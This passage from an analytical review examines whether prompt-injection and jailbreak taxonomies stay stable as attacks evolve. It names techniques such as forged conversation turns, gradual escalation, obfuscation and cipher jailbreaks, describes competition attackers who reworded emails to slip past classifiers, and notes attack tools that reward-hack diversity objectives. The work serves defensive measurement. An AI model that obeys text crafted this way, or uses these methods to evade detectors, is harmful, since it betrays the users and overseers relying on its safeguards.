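They would merge two classes if models turned out to make both decisions at once, or if every technique in one class also fitted the other. They call the number six a heuristic and admit that other counts are possible. For example, combining social engineering with scenario framing would also be reasonable.

A crosswalk tests the six classes of attack construction against the 1,488 categories in 44 taxonomies, standards and labelling schemes published between 2022 and September 2026. Of these categories, 779 fit at least one class, and none needed a seventh. The other 709 describe something besides construction, such as the attacker's goal or the route of delivery.

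The attacks that had seemed newest also fit these categories. Many-shot prompting is structural spoofing when the invented exchanges have speaker labels, because the attacker forges conversation turns. Without the labels, the examples count as instruction manipulation. Fake reasoning, the most successful strategy in Gray Swan's 2026 competition, uses the same technique as labelled many-shot prompts. PIAtlas calls this technique fabricated dialogue.

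Gradual escalation is classed as "commitment", a kind of social engineering in which agreeing to something small leads to agreeing to something larger. Damianakis and Psounis label each turn separately and treat the sequence of turns as delivery. If an attacker splits a request into fragments and sends them over several turns, the construction counts as obfuscation. Poisoned tool descriptions, poisoned memories and messages between agents are delivery channels, so they don't change the list of classes.

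### How much of the stability comes from the definitions?

Nearly half of the categories in the crosswalk don't describe construction, so they could not have counted against the taxonomy. For instance, the taxonomy defines memory as part of delivery, so a category for memory poisoning can't require a new class of construction. The finding that no category needs a seventh class therefore applies only to the 779 categories that describe construction.

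The full set of 44 schemes also leaves out some of the lists where agents have made the most difference. Damianakis and Psounis read Microsoft's taxonomy of agent failures and OWASP's list for agentic applications, but excluded both because they classify something other than attack text. That is a reasonable boundary for a taxonomy of text, but it means the crosswalk can't show whether the field as a whole has been stable.

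Some of the 779 matches are loose. Damianakis and Psounis place "cognitive manipulation", a category from the security company HiddenLayer, in any of five classes depending on the technique. They describe several other placements as only the closest match. A category that can go in most of the available classes is weak evidence that no other class is needed.

Whether gradual escalation counts as a separate class depends on the rules for adding one. It arguably meets the last two conditions, since many independent sources describe it and it has its own kind of defence, monitoring whole conversations. But it can't meet the first while turn structure counts as delivery. MLCommons' rules for new branches exclude it in much the same way.

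Labelling each turn separately can also miss how an attack works. PIAtlas gives each class a test that an annotator can apply to the text alone. In the Crescendo experiment on Llama 2, however, the last message worked because it referred back to an earlier turn without naming the forbidden word. Read alone, that message is a plain request with no sign of commitment. How serious this problem is depends on whether multi-turn attacks need more than one turn to work, which is still disputed.

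A further weakness is that one of the three sources used to derive the taxonomy was attacks already in papers and datasets, so the six classes' coverage of those attacks doesn't show that they can cover new ones. It is also easy for broad categories to remain in use as attacks change. For example, Wei and colleagues proposed two causes of jailbreaks in 2023, and NIST still listed both in 2025. Attacks first published after October 2026 would be a fairer test, especially if someone who didn't help create the taxonomy classified them.

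The data come from injections too, which limits what they can show about jailbreaks. Damianakis and Psounis combined 20 public datasets into a collection of 444,498 distinct attack instructions, but excluded benchmarks made up purely of jailbreaks or harmful requests. The collection still includes tricks that began as jailbreaks, such as personas and bans on refusing, when people also use them in injections. For jailbreaks on a bare model, the evidence of stability comes almost entirely from the crosswalk.

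Nobody outside the project has checked that crosswalk. The paper's human check covers a different step, in which Claude Opus 5.5 labelled 8,663 attack templates (attack texts, with the specific request removed where possible). Damianakis labelled 300 of them without seeing the model's labels. The two sets of labels matched on 97.7% of the yes-or-no decisions about classes, but the full set of techniques was identical for only 56% of the templates. Because only one person labelled templates, the check can't show whether two people would apply the classes consistently.

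A more independent test used software to group 4,663 benchmark templates by similarity, without showing it any labels. Within a benchmark, two templates with the same techniques were grouped together 98% of the time, compared with 39% for templates with different techniques, so technique affects the text. But templates with identical techniques from different benchmarks were grouped together only 0.3% of the time, well below the 15% for random pairs. An attack's source therefore affected its text much more than its techniques did. This supports the view that some apparent drift comes from changes in where researchers get their data.

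### What newer schemes record besides construction

If only labels had changed, newer taxonomies would describe the same attack features in different words. Damianakis and Psounis compared 29 of their 44 schemes in more detail, noting which features besides construction each scheme's categories use. The table gives counts for three of them. Lifecycle means the stage of an attack, such as persisting in memory or spreading to other agents, and trust means how much authority the source of the text has.

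| Year of scheme | Schemes | Record delivery | Record lifecycle | Record trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2024 | 9 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 2025–2026 | 14 | 12 | 7 | 3 |

The increase in how often taxonomies record delivery is less impressive than it looks. The taxonomy by Wei and colleagues counts because one of its 30 attacks puts a persona in the system prompt. The MLCommons taxonomy covers only single messages, but it counts because some of its attacks place the harmful part at the end of a message. The 2024 group also includes two taxonomies that first appeared in 2023, one by Rao and colleagues and one by Kang and colleagues. Moving them to the earlier group would make its figure five out of eight.

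The increase in lifecycle categories is stronger evidence that systems matter. All eight schemes with these categories cover agents or applications, while the four schemes from 2025 and 2026 that cover only models have none. Such categories are of little use in a taxonomy of chatbot prompts, because a single message to a bare model has no memory to persist in and no other agent to infect.

Even so, part of the increase comes from the choice of schemes to compare. For OWASP and MITRE, the comparison includes only the 2026 editions, although OWASP was already classifying risks to whole applications in 2023. The only early scheme with lifecycle categories is by Greshake and colleagues, who anticipated applications that weren't yet on the market.

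Delivery also appears to matter more than construction in many real cases. Damianakis and Psounis broke down 13 publicly disclosed incidents from 2024 to 2026 and found that none used more than three of the six classes. Every incident included instruction manipulation, often in its plainest form. In one, researchers at the browser company Brave took control of the AI browser Comet with a plain instruction hidden behind a spoiler tag on Reddit. Damianakis and Psounis acknowledge that in many of these incidents the decisive trick was how the text arrived or stayed hidden. Construction methods may have stayed stable because they were the least demanding part of the attack.

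### How attackers respond to defences

Most of the datasets behind these comparisons contain attacks that researchers wrote for a benchmark. For *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) instead collected attacks from people who knew which defences they had to beat. In their competition, 839 participants emailed a simulated assistant and tried to make it send an unauthorized email. Participants couldn't see the assistant's replies, but they learned which steps of each attempt had worked.

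The defences included a text classifier, a language model that judged whether an email was an attack, special formatting to mark the emails as data, and TaskTracker, which looks for changes in a model's internal activity after it reads outside text. In the first phase, from December 2024 to February 2025, fewer than 1% of 370,724 submissions got past the defence and made the assistant send exactly the required email.

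Damianakis and Psounis labelled 4,000 templates from that phase and compared them with the 4,663 from 13 benchmarks. A template can belong to several classes.

| Class | Benchmarks | LLMail-Inject |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | 99% | 99% |
| Structural spoofing | 35% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | 5% | 69% |
| Social engineering | 29% | 67% |
| Scenario framing | 14% | 4% |
| Output coercion | 8% | 12% |

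The large gap in obfuscation remains after correcting for labelling errors, at 63% against 5%. Attackers have reason to disguise their text when they know a classifier will read it. All six classes appear in both columns, so the same list covers both sets of attacks, though in very different proportions.

The comparison can't show that defences caused the whole difference. The competition involved one email assistant and a narrow goal, whereas the benchmarks cover many settings. The sample also over-represents attempts that triggered the email tool, and it pools submissions made against different defences. The target model also mattered. Abdelnabi and colleagues report that Microsoft's Phi-3 followed direct instructions, while GPT-4o-mini required text that seemed to fit the user's task.

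In the second phase, in March and April 2025, the organizers strengthened the defences and blocked close paraphrases of earlier attacks. They later ran the same detectors on attacks from both phases that had triggered the tool. The original text classifier caught 60.4% of first-phase attacks but only 42.5% of second-phase attacks. TaskTracker, using the same underlying model throughout, caught 76.1% in the first phase and 89.6% in the second. The attackers seem to have changed how their emails looked more than how those emails affected the model.

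This is fairly good evidence that defences can change attacks within a few months on the same kind of application. However, the organizers changed several defences at once and used only two of the original four email scenarios, so this was not a controlled experiment. The block list also forced participants to find new wording.

Jailbreakers may have moved in the same direction. Role-play dominated the prompts on JailbreakChat in 2023, while 19 of the 28 jailbreaks in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* use ciphers to hide the request and the answer. Those 28 came mostly from experienced red-teamers attacking deployed safeguards. The researchers chose them for variety, so they don't show how common ciphers are among jailbreaks in general. Wei and colleagues had also tested Base64 in 2023, so encoded requests were not new.

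The competition also produced some evidence for stable methods. When Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed its attacks on GPT-4o, 58% worked in the original email setting, and 37% still worked, with the same text, when the model was acting as a coding agent. The change of system was modest, since the coding agent was reading a file of emails and could send email, but many of the attacks didn't depend on the application they were written for.

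The researchers then had GPT-5.4 extract 12 families of techniques from successful second-phase attacks and use them to write 500 new attacks. Without further refinement, 90 of these made GPT-5.4-mini call the tool when it shouldn't have, and 10 worked on GPT-5.2. Both targets were newer than the models in the competition. Judging by their names, most of the 12 families would fit easily into PIAtlas. They include authority spoofing, social pressure, obfuscation and forged summaries.

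### Which methods do agent benchmarks leave out?

A developer can miss a stable method because the usual tests don't include it. Damianakis and Psounis counted a class as covered if at least 5% of a benchmark's templates used it. By that standard, InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench cover two of the six classes, while AgentDojo and a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, cover four. None of the four agent benchmarks has a template that uses scenario framing, the class that contains role-play.

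Two other sources cover all six classes with genuine injections, but they are small. CyberSecEval, a set of security tests from Meta, has 154 templates, and the collection from Greshake and colleagues has 20.

These gaps make it hard to tell whether attacks have changed or a test was too narrow from the start. Fewer than 5% of attacks on benchmarks such as AgentDojo succeeded against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, compared with 32% of attacks replayed from the LLMail-Inject competition. The tasks also differed, so the difference in which attack classes the tests covered may explain only part of the gap. The competition's attackers mostly used known methods in different proportions, but someone who compared only the two percentages could easily conclude that they had invented something new.

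### Drift without a new kind of system

We can test the role of new systems directly by checking whether attacks change when the setting doesn't. *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) did this with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. The jailbreaks were all single messages that people had written by hand and that would work with many different harmful requests. The threat model had no planted documents or tools.

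The researchers trained a detector on the first month of data and left it unchanged. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later, which is a large increase for a provider handling millions of prompts. The attackers can't have been adapting to this detector, because it didn't exist in 2023.

Piet and colleagues suggest that providers were training their models to resist known jailbreaks, so users had to find others. Shen and colleagues had offered a similar explanation for the decline of an early family of DAN prompts. But neither study isolates the effect of a patch, and some jailbreaks might have become popular simply because they were new to the people sharing them.

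The dates are also a problem because most are simulated. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks are repeated samples from only 76 prompts on JailbreakChat, with each sample paired with a different harmful request. The researchers had no record of when people used these prompts, so they based the dates on votes on the website. For each day, they drew ten jailbreaks, favoring prompts with many or fast-rising votes. They treated each prompt as first appearing on the day its net votes peaked.

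According to Shen and colleagues, JailbreakChat stopped updating after May 2023. If so, some jailbreaks that seem new in the simulation's autumn were already months old. The detector would still have faced prompts missing from its training data, but the measured drift would partly reflect slow changes in the prompts' popularity. The roughly 900 jailbreaks from other sites have real dates, but Piet and colleagues do not report the rise in missed attacks for those alone.

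The researchers fixed the detector by retraining it every week on its own guesses about that week's prompts, with no new human labels after the first month. The retrained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period while wrongly flagging 0.1% of harmless prompts. The unchanged detector caught 95.8% at the same rate of false alarms. This kind of retraining only works if most new jailbreaks look a lot like recent ones. The wording therefore changed gradually, which is compatible with a stable set of methods.

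Changing the source of the attacks affected detection far more than nine months of drift did. When Piet and colleagues tested the retrained detector on successful attacks from GCG, it caught only 14% of them. GCG also dates from 2023, but the training data contained nothing like its garbled strings. A researcher who added such attacks to a later collection could therefore record a sudden change even if attackers were still using the same mix of attacks.

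If "drift" includes any change in the mix or wording of attacks, these results weaken the claim that new systems cause it. In 2023, single-message jailbreaks changed enough to degrade a detector's performance, even though they didn't use longer context windows, planted documents or tools. The timing alone therefore doesn't establish that agents caused the fall in the share of safety-bypass attacks that Iyer and colleagues measured. Better defences against harmful answers, or more interest in agents among researchers, could have contributed.

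The claim holds up better for categories that require a particular feature. Nothing in the 2023 data suggests that patching a chatbot would have led anyone to create categories for memory poisoning or attacks between agents. To separate the causes further, researchers would need to collect attacks on a plain chatbot and on an agent over the same period, using the same rules. The agent's features would be the likely reason for any new categories that appeared only for the agent, while defences or shared attack techniques would better explain any that appeared for both.

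## How should people who rely on a taxonomy deal with drift?

Suppose a company tests its chatbot against the ten patterns from JailbreakChat, finds that none of them works, and reports that the model resists all known jailbreak types. That claim covers only the chatbot, so it no longer applies if the company connects the model to an email account. It also assumes that attackers send a single message, which excludes those who escalate over several turns. The ten patterns include only jailbreaks known to the users of one website in the spring of 2023.

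An incomplete list also errs in a predictable direction. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AutoPI*, a paper on automated attacks against agents, explain why with an inequality:

**lowest R among the classes tested ≥ lowest R among all classes**

R is the share of test scenarios in which a model resists the best attacker limited to one class of attack. Real attackers can use whichever class works, so the right-hand side is the one that matters. Leaving out a class can make a model look safer than it is, but never less safe.

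Even a strong general search for attacks can underuse a particular technique. Damianakis and Psounis cite Google DeepMind results in which Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but resisted one restricted to turn injection, a form of structural spoofing, in only 36%.

Gaps in training data can also do harm. In one reported case from Anthropic, training a model to recognize injections in tool results made early versions more likely to follow instructions in text a user had pasted in. Anyone who tested only tool results would have recorded an improvement.

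### What to record about each attack

Testers can limit the effects of drift by recording an attack's construction, delivery and goal in separate fields, as PIAtlas does. When a new channel appears, they only need to add a value to the delivery field. They can also write down conditions for adding or merging classes, as PIAtlas also does, so that a new name doesn't automatically become a new class.

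Hong and colleagues sorted 272 studies with three linked taxonomies, covering what attackers do, how defences work, and which model weaknesses attacks exploit. Each method gets every label that applies. Many-shot prompting, for example, appears under both few-shot learning and the exploitation of context length, so nobody has to decide whether it belongs in an old category or a new one, and later readers can count it either way.

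They also tie each result to the model, attack, defence, sample of requests and judge. This is necessary because a category's success rate is of little use if it depends on a single attack. In their tests of 20 attacks on 11 models, attacks that disguise the text led the other categories by 2.3 percentage points on models available only through an interface. Without one method, CodeChameleon, that category trailed by 1.7 points.

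The judging setup mattered even more. Hong and colleagues gave a standard classifier the same saved answers twice, once with the original harmful request and once with the attacker's rewritten version. The share it marked as harmful differed by 71 to 87 percentage points. They compared automated judges only with one another and left checks against human labels for later.

Their tests covered single messages. For conversations, Ulurmak and Kurban, who reviewed 373 studies, want researchers to report four more things:

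- the maximum number of turns;
- whether the attacker can see hidden signals from the safety system;
- whether the conversation starts afresh between trials;
- whether success means one harmful reply or a completed harmful task.

They also advise fixing the number of attempts in advance and checking how different the attempts are, since ten rewordings of one prompt are not ten independent tries. Noting how much of the interaction a monitor must see would also be useful.

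### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose two coders have 200 attempts to attack a chatbot and 200 to attack an agent. Their 2023 codebook has the three types from Liu and colleagues (pretending, attention shifting and privilege escalation) and a "none of these" option. To keep the arithmetic simple, each coder gives each attempt one label. The numbers are invented.

The coders will sometimes agree by luck, so they use Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that corrects for this:

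**κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)**

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Each coder puts 40 of the 200 agent attempts under pretending, 20 under attention shifting, 60 under privilege escalation and 80 under "none". Coders who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree on 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.3² + 0.4² = 30% of attempts. These two agree on 134, or 67%, so kappa is (0.67 − 0.30) ÷ (1 − 0.30) = 0.53.

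They then add a delivery label, which records whether the user typed the text or it arrived in outside content. They also agree to judge the wording as if the user had typed it, and recode the agent attempts.

| Construction labels | Chatbot, 2023 codebook | Agent, 2023 codebook | Agent, with delivery recorded separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coders agree | 170 (85%) | 134 (67%) | 180 (90%) |
| Agreement expected by chance | 35.5% | 30% | 30% |
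| Kappa | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Both coders chose "none" | 7 (3.5%) | 54 (27%) | 54 (27%) |
| Only one coder chose "none" | 6 (3%) | 52 (26%) | 12 (6%) |

The last two rows distinguish a missing category from a vague one. When both coders choose "none", they agree that nothing in the codebook fits, which suggests that a category is missing. Suppose they reread those 54 attempts and find that 46 are plain commands, without disguise or persuasion. If they added a category for plain commands, the attempts that neither coder could place would fall to 8 in 200, close to the chatbot's level. They would also have to recode the chatbot attempts, in case some of those fit the new category.

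When only one coder chooses "none", a vague definition is the more likely cause. In 44 of the 52 split cases, the other coder chose privilege escalation. Many of these cases were planted notices made to look like system messages, and neither coder had decided whether privilege escalation could come from anyone but the user. A clearer rule was enough to fix this, and another category would only have created another source of disagreement.

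Kappa alone would have hidden the missing category. Agreeing on "none" counts as agreement, so kappa is highest in the last column even though more than a quarter of the attempts there still have no category.

The delivery label needs its own check. On the agent attempts, the coders agree on 194 of 200, and each marks 60 as typed by the user and 140 as outside content, so kappa is (0.97 − 0.58) ÷ 0.42 = 0.93. On the chatbot attempts, the user typed everything, so expected agreement is 100% and kappa is undefined (zero divided by zero). The people sorting prompts from JailbreakChat had little reason to create this label, because it would have had the same value for every prompt.

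Treating an attempt as covered just because it has a delivery label would be a mistake. Every attack has some delivery method, so the share of unplaced attempts would drop to zero even if no one had learned how the attacks work.

### Do taxonomies help the people who use them?

There is little direct evidence on how to deal with drift. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) had 48 master's students in Rome attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. The students produced 1,364 multi-turn dialogues, mostly in Italian, of which 185 succeeded. The researchers labelled the dialogues with a taxonomy of seven families: impersonation, persuasion, privilege escalation, cognitive overload, obfuscation, goal conflict and data poisoning. They gave most dialogues several labels.

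They also kept a "No Technique" label for dialogues in which students simply asked. Of these 110 dialogues, 6.4% succeeded, compared with 9.4% to 17.2% for the seven families. The label provides a baseline and keeps coders from forcing a plain request into the nearest category.

The researchers then asked GPT-5 to detect jailbreak attempts from the user's messages, with and without the taxonomy in its instructions. With the taxonomy, it detected attempts in 78.0% of the 91 dialogues, up from 65.9% without it. GPT-5 caught 13 attempts only with the taxonomy and two only without it. If the taxonomy made no difference, a split that lopsided would occur less than 1% of the time, so the improvement is probably real.

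It is less clear whether the taxonomy is useful, because all 91 dialogues were successful jailbreaks. A detector that flagged every conversation would have scored 100%. The taxonomy may have helped GPT-5 recognize attacks, or a long list of tricks may just have made the model more suspicious. Only a test that included harmless dialogues could distinguish between these explanations. Giarrusso and colleagues had also refined the taxonomy using attacks from the same challenge, so the test doesn't show how well it would work on later attacks.

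GPT-5 remained poor at naming the techniques. Its average recall (the share of the correct labels it found) rose from 0.22 to 0.26 for the seven families and from 0.14 to 0.20 at the next level down. A company could reasonably try a taxonomy as a prompt for a detector, but it shouldn't rely on labels produced this way to measure drift.

### Thousands of attacks, few techniques

A taxonomy can also show whether a large collection of attacks contains much variety. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports on a study in which researchers from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH ran two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282.

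The researchers retrained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies against three unfamiliar attacks. Against the most successful attack, the copy trained on the larger collection failed on 19 of 40 tasks, and the other failed on 11. The larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups they tried.

A gap of eight tasks could be partly luck, and the researchers had picked those 40 because simple attacks already worked on them. Their explanation is still plausible. Once a tool finds a trick that works, it tends to repeat it, so the model trains on thousands of rewordings of a few attacks. Both tools had checks to encourage variety, but the checks compared wording, and RL-Hammer satisfied its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. Its developers had already warned in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (2025) that attack models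 tend to "reward-hack" diversity objectives, raising the score without producing the variety it was meant to measure.

Damianakis and Psounis collect further examples. In PIMiner, another attack tool, two of seven strategies supply about 80% of the examples it learns from. In tests of the ASPIRE system, a search that kept refining what worked had a higher success rate than one that kept trying new things (45.5% against 40.0%) but found fewer distinct vulnerabilities (24 against 81).

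They therefore report, alongside the success rate, technique coverage, which is the share of a taxonomy's techniques that produced at least one successful attack. Their own tool covered over 90% of PIAtlas techniques against the open model Qwen3.6-35B, and no rival tool passed 65%. The comparison favours them because their tool works through PIAtlas one entry at a time. They reduced this circularity by labelling every tool's attacks from the text alone and adding a measure of variety that uses no taxonomy.

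The Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH team used a similar idea in training, giving an extra reward to attacks that used a new technique. Ordinary injections then worked less than 0.5% of the time on average, although attackers who rewrote their text over about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. Such a reward depends on up-to-date categories. If two different attacks share a label, the second earns nothing extra, so the training does less to encourage the tool to look for it.

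### Revise the list or freeze it?

Frequent revision makes results hard to compare over time. Executive Offense's *The Arcanum Prompt Injection Taxonomy 1.6.1* describes an update that expanded one practitioner's taxonomy from 107 entries to 172. Suppose a company's tests had covered 90 of the old entries, or 84%. If all 90 remained after the update, its coverage would fall to 52%, even though neither its tests nor its model had changed. The new version at least gives every entry a citable code, so testers can report exactly which ones they covered.

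A frozen list has the opposite problem, because developers learn to pass it. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have already saturated the robustness tests in common use. A perfect score on such a test can't distinguish a model that resists injections from one that resists only the injections in the test. Anthropic similarly warns, in a system card quoted by Damianakis and Psounis, that fixed sets of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security".

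Whether to update a taxonomy or keep it fixed depends on its purpose. MLCommons has good reason to keep its categories fixed, since it wants to compare models from different years. A company deciding whether to release an agent needs a taxonomy that covers current attacks, even if the results can't be compared with last year's. Providers can also retrain a detector every week without changing the categories.

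Ulurmak and Kurban suggest combining the two approaches, with a stable set of anchor items, fresh items that developers haven't seen, dated releases and periodic checks by people. The anchors show whether a model has changed, and the fresh items cover what they miss. The equivalent for a taxonomy is to recode the same sample of old attacks under each new version. Because the attacks in that sample stay the same, any growth in a category comes from changed definitions.

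When a team has to choose between revising its taxonomy and keeping it fixed, revising is usually safer. Revision makes new results harder to compare with old ones, though a team that has kept its raw attacks can recode them later and recover most of the comparison. But it can't go back and test a product before release for an attack that wasn't on its list. Recoding depends on what records the team kept, and Hong and colleagues recommend keeping failed runs, query logs and settings as well as successes.

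The company with the chatbot could then make a narrower claim. It might report that in November 2026 it tested a named version of its agent, with email and calendar access, against an outsider who controlled one email and had 100 attempts. It would also name the taxonomy version, list the techniques it tried and those it skipped, and give the share of attacks that fitted no category. The claim would apply only until the company added another tool.
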